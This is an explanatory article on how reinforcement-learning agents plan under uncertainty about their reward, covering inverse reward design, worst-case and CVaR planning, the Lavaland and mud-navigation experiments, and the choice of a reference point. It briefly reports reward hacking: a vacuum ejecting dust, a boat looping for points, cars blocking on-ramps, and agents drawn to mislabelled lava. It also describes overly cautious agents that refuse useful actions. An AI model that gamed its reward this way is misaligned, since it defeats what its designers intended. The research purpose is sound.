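# Pessimism under reward uncertainty and the pull toward familiar states

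## What does it mean for an agent to be pessimistic about its reward?

Pessimism under reward uncertainty is a way for an agent to choose actions when it is unsure what it should achieve. The agent makes a low estimate of each option's value, lower where it knows less, and takes the option with the highest estimate. The idea is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a course of action from numerical rewards. Agents that follow this rule tend to stay in situations where they have good evidence about their reward. This tendency has appeared in research on inverse reward design, which treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, and on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset with no further interaction during training.

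### States, actions and rewards

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. At each step, the agent is in some state, such as a robot's position on a map, and takes an action. It then moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and a reward function assigns a number to the step. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from what the agent has observed so far. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1. The problem is hard because an action can earn a high reward now but lead to a state from which the agent can earn no further reward.

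In the model, the reward function is given, but in practice somebody has to write it or a system has to learn it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore distinguishes the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which is the one the designer wrote down (or the system learned) and may differ. The paper gives two stock examples of the difference: a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so it can collect more, and a racing boat in a video game that loops in place for points and never wins the race.

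An agent can treat its proxy reward as final, or it can keep a reward hypothesis set, which contains all the reward functions that its evidence has not ruled out, often with a probability for each. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies agents that infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. In that setting, the set is unbounded even if the agent knows the expert's policy exactly. All the reward functions in the set explain the behaviour equally well in the environment where the expert acted, but they can imply different policies in a new environment.

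### Uncertainty about reward, about the world, and chance

Suppose a delivery robot could cross an icy yard. It may know that exactly one crossing in ten ends in a fall, which is chance that no amount of study will remove. Or it may not know how slippery the yard is, and so doubt the one-in-ten figure itself, which is uncertainty about how the world responds. The robot is uncertain about reward only in a third case, where it knows everything about the ice but not whether the owner minds wheel marks on the flower bed underneath.

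*A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) uses the standard terms, aleatoric uncertainty for chance and epistemic uncertainty for lack of knowledge. More information can in principle reduce only the epistemic part. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024) expresses this distinction as a formula, which splits the variance of an agent's return into the variance of the expected return across candidate models plus the average variance within each model. With unlimited data, the variance across models tends to zero, but the variance within them need not.

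Doubt about the reward is also epistemic, but unlimited data can remove it only if the data bear on the reward. A million more crossings of the yard would show the agent how slippery it is but leave it just as unsure about the flower bed. Similarly, Lazzati and Metelli's set remains unbounded even with infinitely many demonstrations.

### Two kinds of familiar state

"Familiar" can mean that a state occurs in the agent's data. The data support is the set of state-action pairs that have positive probability under the distribution that produced the data. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, measure a policy's familiarity using its visitation distribution, which records how often the policy visits each pair, with later steps discounted. They divide each pair's visitation frequency by its frequency in the data and take the largest ratio. A ratio of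 3 means that the policy visits no pair more than three times as often as it occurs in the data. If the policy can visit a pair outside the support, the ratio is infinite.

"Familiar" can also mean that the designer had the state in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer writes a proxy reward to produce good behaviour in a particular training environment. On that assumption, the proxy is good evidence about the true reward in that environment but poor evidence about anything the environment lacked.

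An agent can be uncertain about its reward but not about how the world responds to its actions, or the other way around. Suppose a designer thought only of grass and dirt when writing a robot's reward, but the robot's logs contain thousands of gravel crossings. If the logs record only movements, the robot can learn from them how its wheels behave on gravel, but not whether driving on it is undesirable. Conversely, a designer may include a penalty for ice even though no robot has ever driven on it. An offline learner's dataset usually contains rewards as well as movements, so a gap in the data leaves it uncertain about both the reward and how the world responds.

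### Why expected reward hides disagreement

The obvious way to use a set of reward hypotheses is to weight each by its probability and maximise the average return. This is the same as planning with a single reward function, their weighted mean.

The proof is short. Write d(s, a) for the policy's visitation distribution. Apart from a constant factor, the policy's expected return under a reward function r is

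Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all states s and actions a.

Now let hypothesis r_i have probability p_i. The average return over the hypotheses is Σ_i p_i Σ d(s, a) · r_i(s, a). Since d depends on the policy and the world but not on which hypothesis is true, we can swap the sums to get Σ d(s, a) · [Σ_i p_i r_i(s, a)], where the bracketed term is the mean reward. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this linearity to identify the best policy on average as the optimal policy for the mean reward, and Lazzati and Metelli prove the same for any weighting of their feasible rewards, with cost constraints added. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see it as a reason not to plan this way, because the agent would discard all the uncertainty it had computed. Such a planner would value a state worth 7 under every hypothesis and a state worth either 10 or −20, with a mean of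 7, equally.

The equivalence assumes that the agent learns nothing on the way about which hypothesis is true. If it could learn this, its later actions might depend on what it had learned, and d would then differ between hypotheses. The equivalence also doesn't carry over to uncertainty about how the world responds, because transition probabilities multiply along a path. For that kind of uncertainty, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) report in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* that finding the policy with the best average over several fixed candidate models is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in reasonable time.

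### Making the spread count

Suppose a robot must choose between two routes. The known route gives a reward of 6 under every hypothesis. The shortcut crosses an unknown cell and gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 or −20 with probability 0.1, depending on which hypothesis is true. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so a planner that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut.

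To choose otherwise, the planner needs a rule that still averages over chance but handles ignorance differently. Benyamine and colleagues take an expectation over outcomes within each candidate model, then apply a separate risk measure across the models. Their models differ in transitions, not rewards, but the same nested structure works for reward hypotheses.

Worst-case planning, or maximin, is the crudest such rule. It scores each option by its lowest value across the reward hypothesis set and picks the option with the highest score. The shortcut scores −20, so the robot takes the known route. Once a hypothesis is in the set, its probability doesn't affect the choice.

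Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a policy's average return under the hypotheses where it does worst, up to a chosen share of the probability. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) uses it for agents that learn a reward from demonstrations. For the worst fifth, the shortcut's CVaR is −5, since half of that fifth is the −20 and the other half is 10. For any share q of at least a tenth, the CVaR is 10 − 3/q, which exceeds the known route's 6 only when q is more than three quarters. So even a mildly averse planner keeps to the known route. A related measure, value at risk, is the return that a policy reaches with a chosen probability. At a probability of 0.9 the shortcut's value at risk is 10, and it would still be 10 if the bad outcome were −20,000. Brown and colleagues prefer CVaR partly because value at risk ignores how bad the returns below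 its threshold are.

An uncertainty penalty is subtracted from the estimated reward or value and grows as the evidence gets thinner. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) measures how thin the evidence is by how much sampled hypotheses disagree. It subtracts the variance of their rewards, times a fixed coefficient, from their average reward. If this penalty is applied to the whole route, the shortcut has a variance of 81 and the known route has none, so any coefficient above 1/81 switches the choice from the shortcut to the known route. Offline learners penalize a state and action more when they have less data about them.

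Minimax regret is related to these rules, but it measures how far an option falls short of the best option under each hypothesis. It picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The known route falls 4 short of the shortcut if the unknown cell is harmless, and the shortcut falls 26 short of the known route if the cell is harmful.

| Rule | Known route | Shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
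| Expected reward | 6 | 7 | Shortcut |
| Worst case | 6 | −20 | Known route |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 6 | −5 | Known route |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 6 | −1.1 | Known route |
| Largest regret (smaller is better) | 4 | 26 | Known route |

Worst-case planning and minimax regret agree in this table, but they can disagree. If the shortcut's reward were either 30 or 5, the worst-case planner would still choose the known route, with its reward of 6. Minimax regret would choose the shortcut, which could fall short of the better option by at most 1, while the known route could fall short by 24. Both rules also need bounds on the hypothesized rewards. If the hypotheses include arbitrarily bad rewards for every option, every worst case is infinitely bad and neither rule can rank the options. Lazzati and Metelli make this point about regret and add that nobody can say what bias a particular choice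 of bounds introduces.

Brown and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the fork-in-the-road example above. Their grid has white cells, red cells and an exit, and the agent sees one demonstration that reaches the exit over white cells only. The demonstration suggests that red is worse than white, but not by how much. The researchers sampled 2,000 reward functions consistent with it. The policy optimised for the mean reward crossed the red cells, while a planner that maximised the CVaR of its return relative to the demonstrator's avoided them entirely. A third planner, which maximised the CVaR of its plain return, still crossed one red cell, because white cells were also penalised under some hypotheses, which made a long walk over them risky. In the fork example, the known route has a reward of 6 under every hypothesis, and much of the pull toward familiar states depends on the familiar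 option having this kind of certainty.

Pessimism can also lead an agent to act. In another test from the same paper, a factory decides when to replace the parts of ageing machines. Not replacing them has an uncertain cost, with a small chance of being very large. The policy optimised for the mean reward never replaced any parts, while the policy that maximised CVaR alone always replaced those of the oldest machines.

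### What the known route costs

If the probabilities in the example are right, the cautious robot gives up one unit of expected reward. It has reason to, because the cell is either harmless on every crossing or harmful on every crossing. A hundred crossings are therefore worth 1,000 with probability 0.9 and −2,000 with probability 0.1, and a robot that never observes its true reward gets no signal to stop. If the −20 were instead a matter of chance on each crossing, such as a one-in-ten slip, the losses would average out, and a hundred crossings would bring in about 700, against 600 for the known route.

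The 0.1 probability of harm may also be wrong. The shortcut loses its advantage once that probability exceeds 2/15, or about 0.13, and few reward hypotheses have probabilities known to within three percentage points. Lazzati and Metelli show that even giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1, an apparently neutral starting point, makes some policies more likely than others to be the expert's.

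However, a worst-case planner would refuse the shortcut even if the probability of harm were one in a million, or if the good outcome paid 10,000 instead of 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their risk-averse agent avoids good surprises along with bad ones, including "a giant pot of gold". Brown and colleagues mention an autonomous car that decides never to merge onto a busy highway. Such an agent stays put or repeats familiar behaviour although a better course is open to it. Brown and colleagues also contrast a car that meets an unknown object on the road, which should slow down or go around it, with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor and can carry on with much less risk. Both machines are uncertain about their reward, but the same degree of caution would not suit both. When is it wise to prefer the known route, and when does that preference stop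 the agent from doing anything useful?

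## How does an agent that treats its reward as evidence come to avoid what its designer never considered?

The fork-in-the-road example stipulated which route's reward was certain. A real agent has to work that out, and inverse reward design is a way to do so from the proxy reward and a description of the environment the designer wrote it for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce the method with an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot that must reach a target location. She expects grass lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward that favours quick routes and discourages driving on grass. After deployment, the robot comes across lava. Alice never considered lava, so whatever value her reward function assigns to it is an accident, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight into it.

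Many other reward functions, including some with a huge penalty for lava, would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's lawns and paths. If the robot knows which environment she had in mind, it can infer that her choice of proxy isn't evidence about lava either way. The paper compares this to the way people interpret speech. "Some of the apples are red" usually implies that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The robot similarly interprets Alice's proxy by considering what other rewards she could have written.

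### From a proxy to a probability for each true reward

The method assumes that the more true reward a proxy would produce in the training environment, the more likely the designer is to write it. To turn this into a formula, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use rewards that are weighted sums of features. A trajectory is the sequence of states the robot passes through, and a feature might be the number of grass cells on it. If φ(ξ) lists the features of trajectory ξ and w lists the weights, the trajectory's return is w·φ(ξ), the sum of each feature times its weight.

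Scoring a proxy starts with predicting what a robot would do with it. The model assumes that the robot follows each trajectory in the training environment with probability proportional to exp(w_proxy·φ(ξ)), so it mostly takes trajectories that the proxy rates highly but sometimes takes worse ones. Averaging the features over these trajectories gives φ_proxy, the behaviour that the proxy produces. If the true weights are w, the true return of this behaviour is w·φ_proxy, and the probability that the designer writes this proxy is

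P(proxy | w) = exp(β w·φ_proxy) / Z(w).

The number β expresses how good the designer is at her job. At β = 0 she picks proxies at random, so her choice carries no information. As β grows, she becomes ever more likely to pick the best one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate for the true reward once the agent has seen the proxy:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ_proxy) / Z(w).

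P(w) is the prior, the probability the agent gave to w beforehand. Z(w) is a normalising constant, the sum of exp(β w·φ_i) over every proxy i that the designer could have written. It is constant only for a fixed w, so it can't be dropped from the formula. Without it, the posterior would favour any reward function that gives high returns to everything. A function that adds a million points to every trajectory makes Alice's proxy and all the alternatives look equally excellent, so it doesn't explain why she chose this one.

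Z(w) is also the expensive part. Each term requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do with that proxy, and there may be infinitely many proxies. The paper tries two approximations. One samples a finite set of proxies, solves the training environment for each and adds up the results, and the researchers found that it helped to include the candidate w itself among the samples. The other replaces the total over proxies with a total over trajectories, raised to the power β. The likelihood then becomes

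[exp(w·φ_proxy) / ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ]^β,

which is the likelihood of β demonstrations whose features equal φ_proxy, under a standard model from inverse reinforcement learning (the inference of a reward from behaviour). In other words, the agent solves the training environment with the proxy, treats the result as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and infers a reward from those demonstrations. A designer who is good at writing rewards counts as many demonstrations, and a poor one as few.

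### Why the weight on lava stays open

An invented example shows how the formula handles lava. On the training map, the robot can reach its target over six dirt cells or four grass cells. Dirt has a weight of −1 in every hypothesis, grass has −1 or −3, and lava has −10, 0 or +10. This makes six hypotheses, all equally likely at first. Alice can choose between two proxies, one that sends the robot over the dirt and one that sends it over the grass, and the robot follows its route exactly. She chooses the dirt proxy.

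The dirt route has a true return of −6. The grass route has a true return of −4 if grass has a weight of −1, and −12 if it has a weight of −3. With β = 0.5, a designer who gives grass a weight of −3 would choose the dirt proxy with probability e^−3 / (e^−3 + e^−6), or about 0.95. A designer who gives grass a weight of −1, and so minds it no more than dirt, would choose it with probability e^−3 / (e^−3 + e^−2), or about 0.27. Since the two weights were equally likely before, the probability that grass has a weight of −3 rises from 0.5 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.27), or about 0.78.

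Neither route contains lava, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero in the numerator. It is also multiplied by zero in every term of Z(w), because no proxy could have led the robot over lava on a map that has none. The likelihood is therefore the same whether lava's weight is −10, 0 or +10, and each value keeps its prior probability of one third. Assuming a better designer, by letting β grow without limit, makes the weight on grass certain but leaves the three lava weights equally likely. The approximation that sums over trajectories gives the same result, since no trajectory on the training map touches lava.

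The robot is then deployed on a new map, where it can take a detour over six dirt cells or a shortcut over two dirt cells and one lava cell.

| Weight on lava | Probability | Return of shortcut | Return of detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1/3 | −12 | −6 |
| 0 | 1/3 | −2 | −6 |
| +10 | 1/3 | 8 | −6 |
| Average | | −2 | −6 |
| Worst case | | −12 | −6 |

If the proxy has no penalty for lava, a robot that takes it literally calculates a return of −2 for the shortcut and drives through the lava. A robot that maximises expected reward over the whole posterior does the same, because the average weight on lava is also 0. Only a planner that gives extra weight to the bad hypotheses takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do this by planning for the worst case over a set of weights sampled from the posterior. In this example, the chance that ten samples all miss the weight of −10 is less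 than 2%.

The same calculation leads the agent to avoid any terrain that was missing from the training map, not just lava, as long as its prior allows that terrain to be bad enough.

The prior alone can also make an agent avoid lava. If lava's possible weights had been −10, −5 and 0, the average return of the shortcut would have been −7, and the planner that maximises expected reward would have taken the detour too. It would still have learned nothing about lava from the proxy. It would have avoided the shortcut because somebody had set the range of possible weights so that unknown things were bad on average.

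### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world with four kinds of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared robots that optimised the proxy literally with robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning, and measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

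The simplest version reproduces Alice's mistake. The robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, but the proxy's weight on lava means nothing because the training map had none.

Another version tests reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high proxy reward in a way the designer didn't want. The robot has two sensors, and in training both identify every cell correctly. On the test map, lava cells look like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. Since the sensors always agreed in training, only the sum of their weights affected behaviour there. Suppose a target is worth 10 points and grass nothing. The 10 points could all belong to the first sensor's reading, all belong to the second's, or be split evenly. A real target is worth 10 in all three cases, while a lava cell is worth 10, 5 or 0. The worst-case planner values the lava at 0 and goes to the real target.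 A planner that maximises expected reward would average the three values to 5, and would still go to the lava if the real target were far enough away.

In both versions, the robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal ones. The researchers had first compared several versions of the risk-averse planner on these same two tasks and kept the one that did best, so the results may be slightly flattering. (The versions differed in where they set the zero of reward, and in whether they took the worst case at each step or over the whole trajectory.)

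Both versions also give the robot a ready-made feature for the thing the designer forgot, which real robots lack. In a harder version, the robot never observes the terrain type. It sees 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depends on the cell's terrain. The designer wants the target to be worth 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, and she forgets that lava might exist. To turn these values into a proxy reward on the raw observations, the researchers sampled 1,000 examples of the three safe terrains and fitted a linear reward by regression. The fitted reward assigns some arbitrary value to lava.

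The robot still avoided lava, although no feature represented it. Apart from noise, observations of three terrains can vary in only a few of the 50 dimensions, so the training behaviour provides little evidence about the weights in the rest. If lava's observations differ from the others in those remaining dimensions, the posterior contains some reward functions that penalise lava heavily and others that favour it. The results essentially matched those of the versions with ready-made features.

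The method did worse when the designer used a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and the proxy assigned rewards to those labels. Literal robots also did worse here, because lava has no label of its own and there is a fair chance that the classifier labels at least one lava cell as a target. The paper attributes the weaker performance of inverse reward design to a mismatch between the observed behaviour and the hypotheses used to explain it. The behaviour comes from planning on labels, which are a nonlinear function of the observations, but the hypotheses are linear in the observations. The method must find a linear reward that reproduces the behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that reward is. Finding such a reward is much easier when the proxy is already linear in the observations. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it separately.

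The share of runs that touch lava is also a one-sided measure, since a robot that never moved would score perfectly on it. The experiments show that the robots avoided an unfamiliar terrain that was harmful, but the measure doesn't account for how much longer their routes were, and the test maps had no unfamiliar terrain that was harmless or good.

### What the inference takes for granted

Worst-case planning can only guard against rewards in the reward hypothesis set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if Lavaland encoded terrain as red, green and blue values, the set would probably contain nothing close to the true reward. Yellow is red plus green, so if the reward is a weighted sum of the three colour values, a yellow target must earn the same reward as red lava and green grass together. With lava at −10 and grass at −0.2, the target would be worth −10.2, and no choice of weights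 could make it attractive. Even an agent that computed its posterior perfectly would have no hypothesis that fits what the designer wants. Inference also requires solving the training environment many times, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe as a bottleneck for anything more complex than a grid.

A different problem arises if the proxy was already bad in the training environment. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that inverse reward design assumes the designer's reward leads to near-optimal performance, an assumption that fails in the environments they study. They mention a traffic reward for high average speed, which cars could maximise by blocking highway on-ramps. If this happens on the roads the designer wrote the reward for, inverse reward design will treat blocked on-ramps as evidence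 that the designer wants them blocked. A higher β makes the agent more confident in this mistake.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' own method keeps the proxy reward but adds a learned correction to it. People compare trajectories of an agent trained on the current reward with trajectories of a reference policy, such as a simple rule or a policy already in use. Where the original proxy ranked a pair wrongly, training favors lowering the reward of the trajectory people disliked over raising the reward of the one they liked. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons to reach good policies than methods that learn a reward from scratch. The designer also doesn't have to supply a prior over reward functions, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider hard to get from people. But the method learns that a state is bad from people's comparisons. Someone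 therefore has to see a trajectory that reaches that state, whereas a robot using inverse reward design can avoid lava before anyone has seen the robot near it.

The model of the designer also assumes that her errors are independent. If they are, a designer who writes several proxies will tend to make different mistakes in each, and the mistakes partly cancel. Real designers may make the same mistake every time, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this case to future work. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied more generally how wrong an inferred reward can be when the model of the human is slightly wrong. They constructed worst cases in which small biases in behaviour lead to unbounded errors in the reward. They also identified assumptions, which they regard as reasonable, under which the error in the reward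 grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in a small example, reward learning can produce a reward equal to the optimal value function plus a constant. Such a reward includes the value of what a state leads to as well as the state's own worth. When the example's two parameters are set to ε = 0.5 and M = 10, the best policy earns an average of 2.25 per step, while an agent that maximises the learned reward earns −1. A systematic error like this is much more dangerous to a pessimistic agent than a gap in the evidence, because it can rule out the true reward, and pessimism over the remaining hypotheses then gives no protection. With a gap, the true reward stays in the hypothesis set, where worst-case planning can account for it.

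### Several proxies, and no pessimism

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the most direct successor, uses the same inference for a different purpose, which is to make rewards easier to write. Designers usually tune one reward until it works in every training environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. In independent reward design, designers write a separate proxy for each environment, and the agent multiplies the likelihoods of all the proxies to get a single posterior.

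This works for the same reason that lava's weight stays uncertain. If an environment has no vase, the likelihood of the proxy written for it doesn't depend on the weight for vases, so an arbitrary vase weight in that proxy does no harm. Evidence about the weight comes from environments that do have a vase.

In the user studies, 30 people designed rewards for a grid world and 60 designed them for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Averaged over both tasks, independent design took 51.4% less time than designing one joint reward and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. The designers had an easier job than usual, since the researchers showed them the trajectory that the reward should produce.

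In the grid world, which had five kinds of terrain, independent design helped most when each environment contained three or four of them. When every environment contained all five, the designer had to weigh them all against each other each time, and the advantage disappeared. Ratner and colleagues also found lower regret in new environments when fewer reward functions could produce the desired trajectory in the training environments. Such environments are harder to design for, but a proxy that works in them rules out more alternatives.

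However, the robot plans with the mean of the posterior, which the paper acknowledges ignores the uncertainty. For terrain absent from all the training environments, it therefore plans with the average of the prior, as the second robot in the lava example did. Independent reward design makes the familiar region larger and maps it more accurately, but gives the robot no reason to stay there.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) takes another approach to the designer's blind spots. It generates environments in which the current proxy leads to high regret and shows them to the designer, so that she can discover hazards like the lava before the robot encounters them.

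### A robot that had never seen mud

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a simulated ground vehicle in a 3-D village. The robot inferred weights for asphalt, grass and mud from human demonstrations rather than from a proxy reward. In the demonstrations, a person drove it almost entirely on asphalt, in a part of the village without mud. Each weight could be −2, −1, 0 or 1, which makes 64 possible reward functions.

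Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan with many reward functions after deployment. Ellis and colleagues settle on a single one at the end of training, so planning takes less computation. For each terrain, they measure how evenly the posterior is spread over the possible weights, on a scale from 0 (certainty) to 1 (completely even). If the value reaches a threshold, the terrain gets the lowest possible weight, −2. Otherwise it gets its average weight under the posterior.

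The comparison method was maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which produces one best-fitting reward and no measure of uncertainty. Since the demonstrations contained no mud, mud's weight stayed at its starting value of 0. Grass ended up with a weight of −0.304, so the robot preferred mud to grass. The table gives the average share of the trajectory spent in mud over five runs, with the average path length in brackets. The risk-averse robot in the table started from a nearly uniform prior.

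| Test scenario | Risk-averse method | Maximum entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% (335.8) | 31% (327.0) |
| 2 | 0% (436.0) | 17% (267.2) |
| 3 | 0% (454.6) | 90% (465.0) |

The risk-averse robot avoided mud completely in two of the three scenarios. In the second scenario, this made its route 63% longer. In the third, it avoided mud on a slightly shorter route than the other robot's.

The pessimistic rule never came into play in this experiment, so the results don't clearly support pessimism. The researchers set the threshold at 0.99, and the spread for mud was 0.981, so mud received its average weight of −0.687 rather than the worst case of −2. A uniform distribution over −2, −1, 0 and 1 already averages −0.5, so most of mud's low weight came from the range of values that the researchers allowed. This is a case in which the prior produces the avoidance and the planner only averages,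 so the experiment mainly compares two default values for a terrain that nobody had demonstrated, 0 and about −0.7.

Ellis and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.95 would have activated the rule, but both mud and grass would have received −2. The demonstrations had included too little grass to settle its weight, so the robot would have treated terrain its driver merely tended to avoid as just as bad as terrain its driver had never met. They take this as a sign of how much an informative prior matters. Under the informative prior they tried, the robot spent only 6% of its path in mud in the first scenario. The method also requires the robot to recognise mud as a separate category, and in these experiments the simulator supplied the correct label for every pixel. This setup therefore corresponds to the easy version of Lavaland, not the one with 50 raw numbers per cell.

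### Rewards that language models write

Since then, people have started using language models to write reward functions, so the designer may now be a model rather than a person. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) presents a system that generates reward functions from a text description of a machine and its task, then evaluates them and selects among them. It finds that the candidates vary widely in quality and that the average one fails, so the system needs several runs to find a good one. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures uncertainty in the reward code to find and refine ambiguous components. Both use the variation to find a better reward function, whereas inverse reward design would pass the uncertainty on to the planner.

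It isn't obvious how to apply inverse reward design to rewards of this kind. If the average candidate fails, an unselected candidate is weak evidence of what anyone wants, and β should be low. The method also needs a training environment, because its conclusions about lava all follow from knowing that the training map had none. A reward written from a text description has no such map. One could use the simulator in which the system tested the reward, but the language model may have written the reward for other situations, or for none that anyone could specify.

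Other recent work does keep a set of possible rewards, but infers it from something other than a proxy. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) represents the possible weights of a linear reward as a region that shrinks as people state which of two options they prefer. As in Alice's case, if neither trajectory contains lava, lava's weight cancels out of the comparison and the region doesn't narrow in that direction. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a posterior over the reward functions that a language model's outputs appear to optimise. They start from a prior centred on zero for every weight, and interpret a wide posterior as a sign that many rewards fit the observed behaviour. A planner that averaged over such a posterior would treat anything the data didn't cover as neutral. By contrast, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, use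 a language model to recover a reward function from expert trajectories as executable code. People can read the code and might notice that it never mentions lava.

Language can also resolve uncertainty about the reward incorrectly. *Masked IRL* (2025) addresses demonstrations that leave unclear which features the reward depends on, for example whether a robot arm's distance from a laptop matters. It pairs each demonstration with an instruction and uses a language model to determine which features matter. In one variant, it sets the others to zero before they reach the reward model. This is sensible if nobody cares about the laptop, but if the speaker forgot to mention a hazard, it has the opposite effect to inverse reward design, because the robot becomes certain that the hazard is irrelevant.

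A language model might instead supply the prior, since it has read that lava is dangerous and doesn't need to learn this from a training map. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran four language models, all released in 2025, as agents in text versions of small grid worlds, without telling them the goal or the reward. In a task where the agents had to cope with a changed environment containing lava, average scores ranged from −54.7 to −6.5, against a maximum of about 40. The agents' written reasoning identified the lava tiles correctly, so ignorance about lava doesn't seem to explain the low scores. In one failed run, GPT-5-mini tried to go through a gap in the lava, but misjudged which column it was in and moved up into a lava tile.

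## When every option is uncertain, what does a worst-case planner fall back on?

In the lava example, the detour returned −6 whatever lava was worth, so the worst-case planner could fall back on an option of certain value. That certainty depended on where zero was set on the reward scale, and with a different zero the same planner would have driven through the lava.

A robot is unsure which of two reward hypotheses, A or B, is correct. It can take its familiar route (X), which returns 10 under A and 2 under B, or stay where it is (Y), which returns 4 under both. The worst case is 2 for X and 4 for Y, so a worst-case planner picks Y. If we instead measure returns relative to X, we subtract 10 from both options under A and 2 from both under B. X then returns 0 under both hypotheses, while Y returns −6 under A and 2 under B. The planner now picks X, even though the difference between the two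 options under each hypothesis hasn't changed.

| What counts as zero | X under A and B | Y under A and B | Worst case for X | Worst case for Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns as first given | 10, 2 | 4, 4 | 2 | 4 | Y |
| Y | 6, −2 | 0, 0 | −2 | 0 | Y |
| X | 0, 0 | −6, 2 | 0 | −6 | X |
| The best option under each hypothesis | 0, −2 | −6, 0 | −2 | −6 | X |

The last row is minimax regret with the sign reversed. The largest regret is 2 for X and 6 for Y, so X is the minimax regret choice.

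### Why the evidence doesn't supply a zero

If we add 100 to every return under A, the best option under A stays the best, so A predicts the same behaviour as before. We therefore can't distinguish the two versions of A by observing behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a form of this for inverse reward design. If all the features in the training environment shift by a constant vector, then under each hypothesis every trajectory's return changes by the same amount. That amount differs between hypotheses, but the posterior stays the same.

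A planner that maximises expected reward can ignore these constants, because they add the same amount to every option's average. A worst-case planner can't, because it finds the minimum by comparing a return under A with a return under B, and that comparison depends on both constants. It needs a reference point, which is a state, trajectory or average behaviour whose value is zero under every hypothesis.

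The choice depends largely on which option serves as the zero reference point. That option has a worst case of exactly 0, while any option that ranks below it under even one hypothesis has a negative worst case. The planner therefore picks the reference option unless another beats it under every hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this argument for two actions and consider the result clearly undesirable, because the zeros of a feature encoding are usually arbitrary. In the lava example, setting the shortcut to zero makes the detour worth 6, −4 or −14, depending on whether lava's weight is −10, 0 or +10. The detour's worst case is −14 and the shortcut's is 0, so the cautious robot takes the shortcut through the lava.

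The rule also applies to random mixtures of options. Suppose one alternative gains 5 over the reference under A and loses 1 under B, while another loses 1 under A and gains 5 under B. Neither beats the reference under both hypotheses, but a coin toss between them gains 2 on average under each.

### Three zeros for the Lavaland robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points before they ran the Lavaland experiments, one of which was the robot's initial state. If that state's features are all zero, every hypothesis assigns the same value to staying there, so the robot stays, or tries to, when the values they assign to everything else differ widely. The researchers consider this desirable, and it is if waiting is harmless.

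Another fallback was the average behaviour that the proxy reward produces in the training environment. The planner subtracts the average training features from those of each option, so it defaults to matching what it would have done in training. A robot that used to follow dirt paths looks for a route with a similar mix of terrain.

The third subtracts a different constant under each hypothesis:

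c_i = log ∫ exp(w_i·φ(ξ)) dξ,

where the integral runs over all trajectories ξ in the environment. The trajectories with the highest returns dominate this integral, so c_i is a smoothed version of the best return available under hypothesis i. If there are finitely many trajectories, it exceeds the best return by at most the logarithm of their number. The score w_i·φ(ξ) − c_i is the log probability that a nearly optimal robot with reward w_i would take trajectory ξ. The planner therefore favours trajectories that compare well with the alternatives under every hypothesis. In the example with X and Y, the constants are about 10.00 and 4.13. This gives X a worst case of −2.13 and Y a worst case of −6.00, so the planner chooses X, as minimax regret does.

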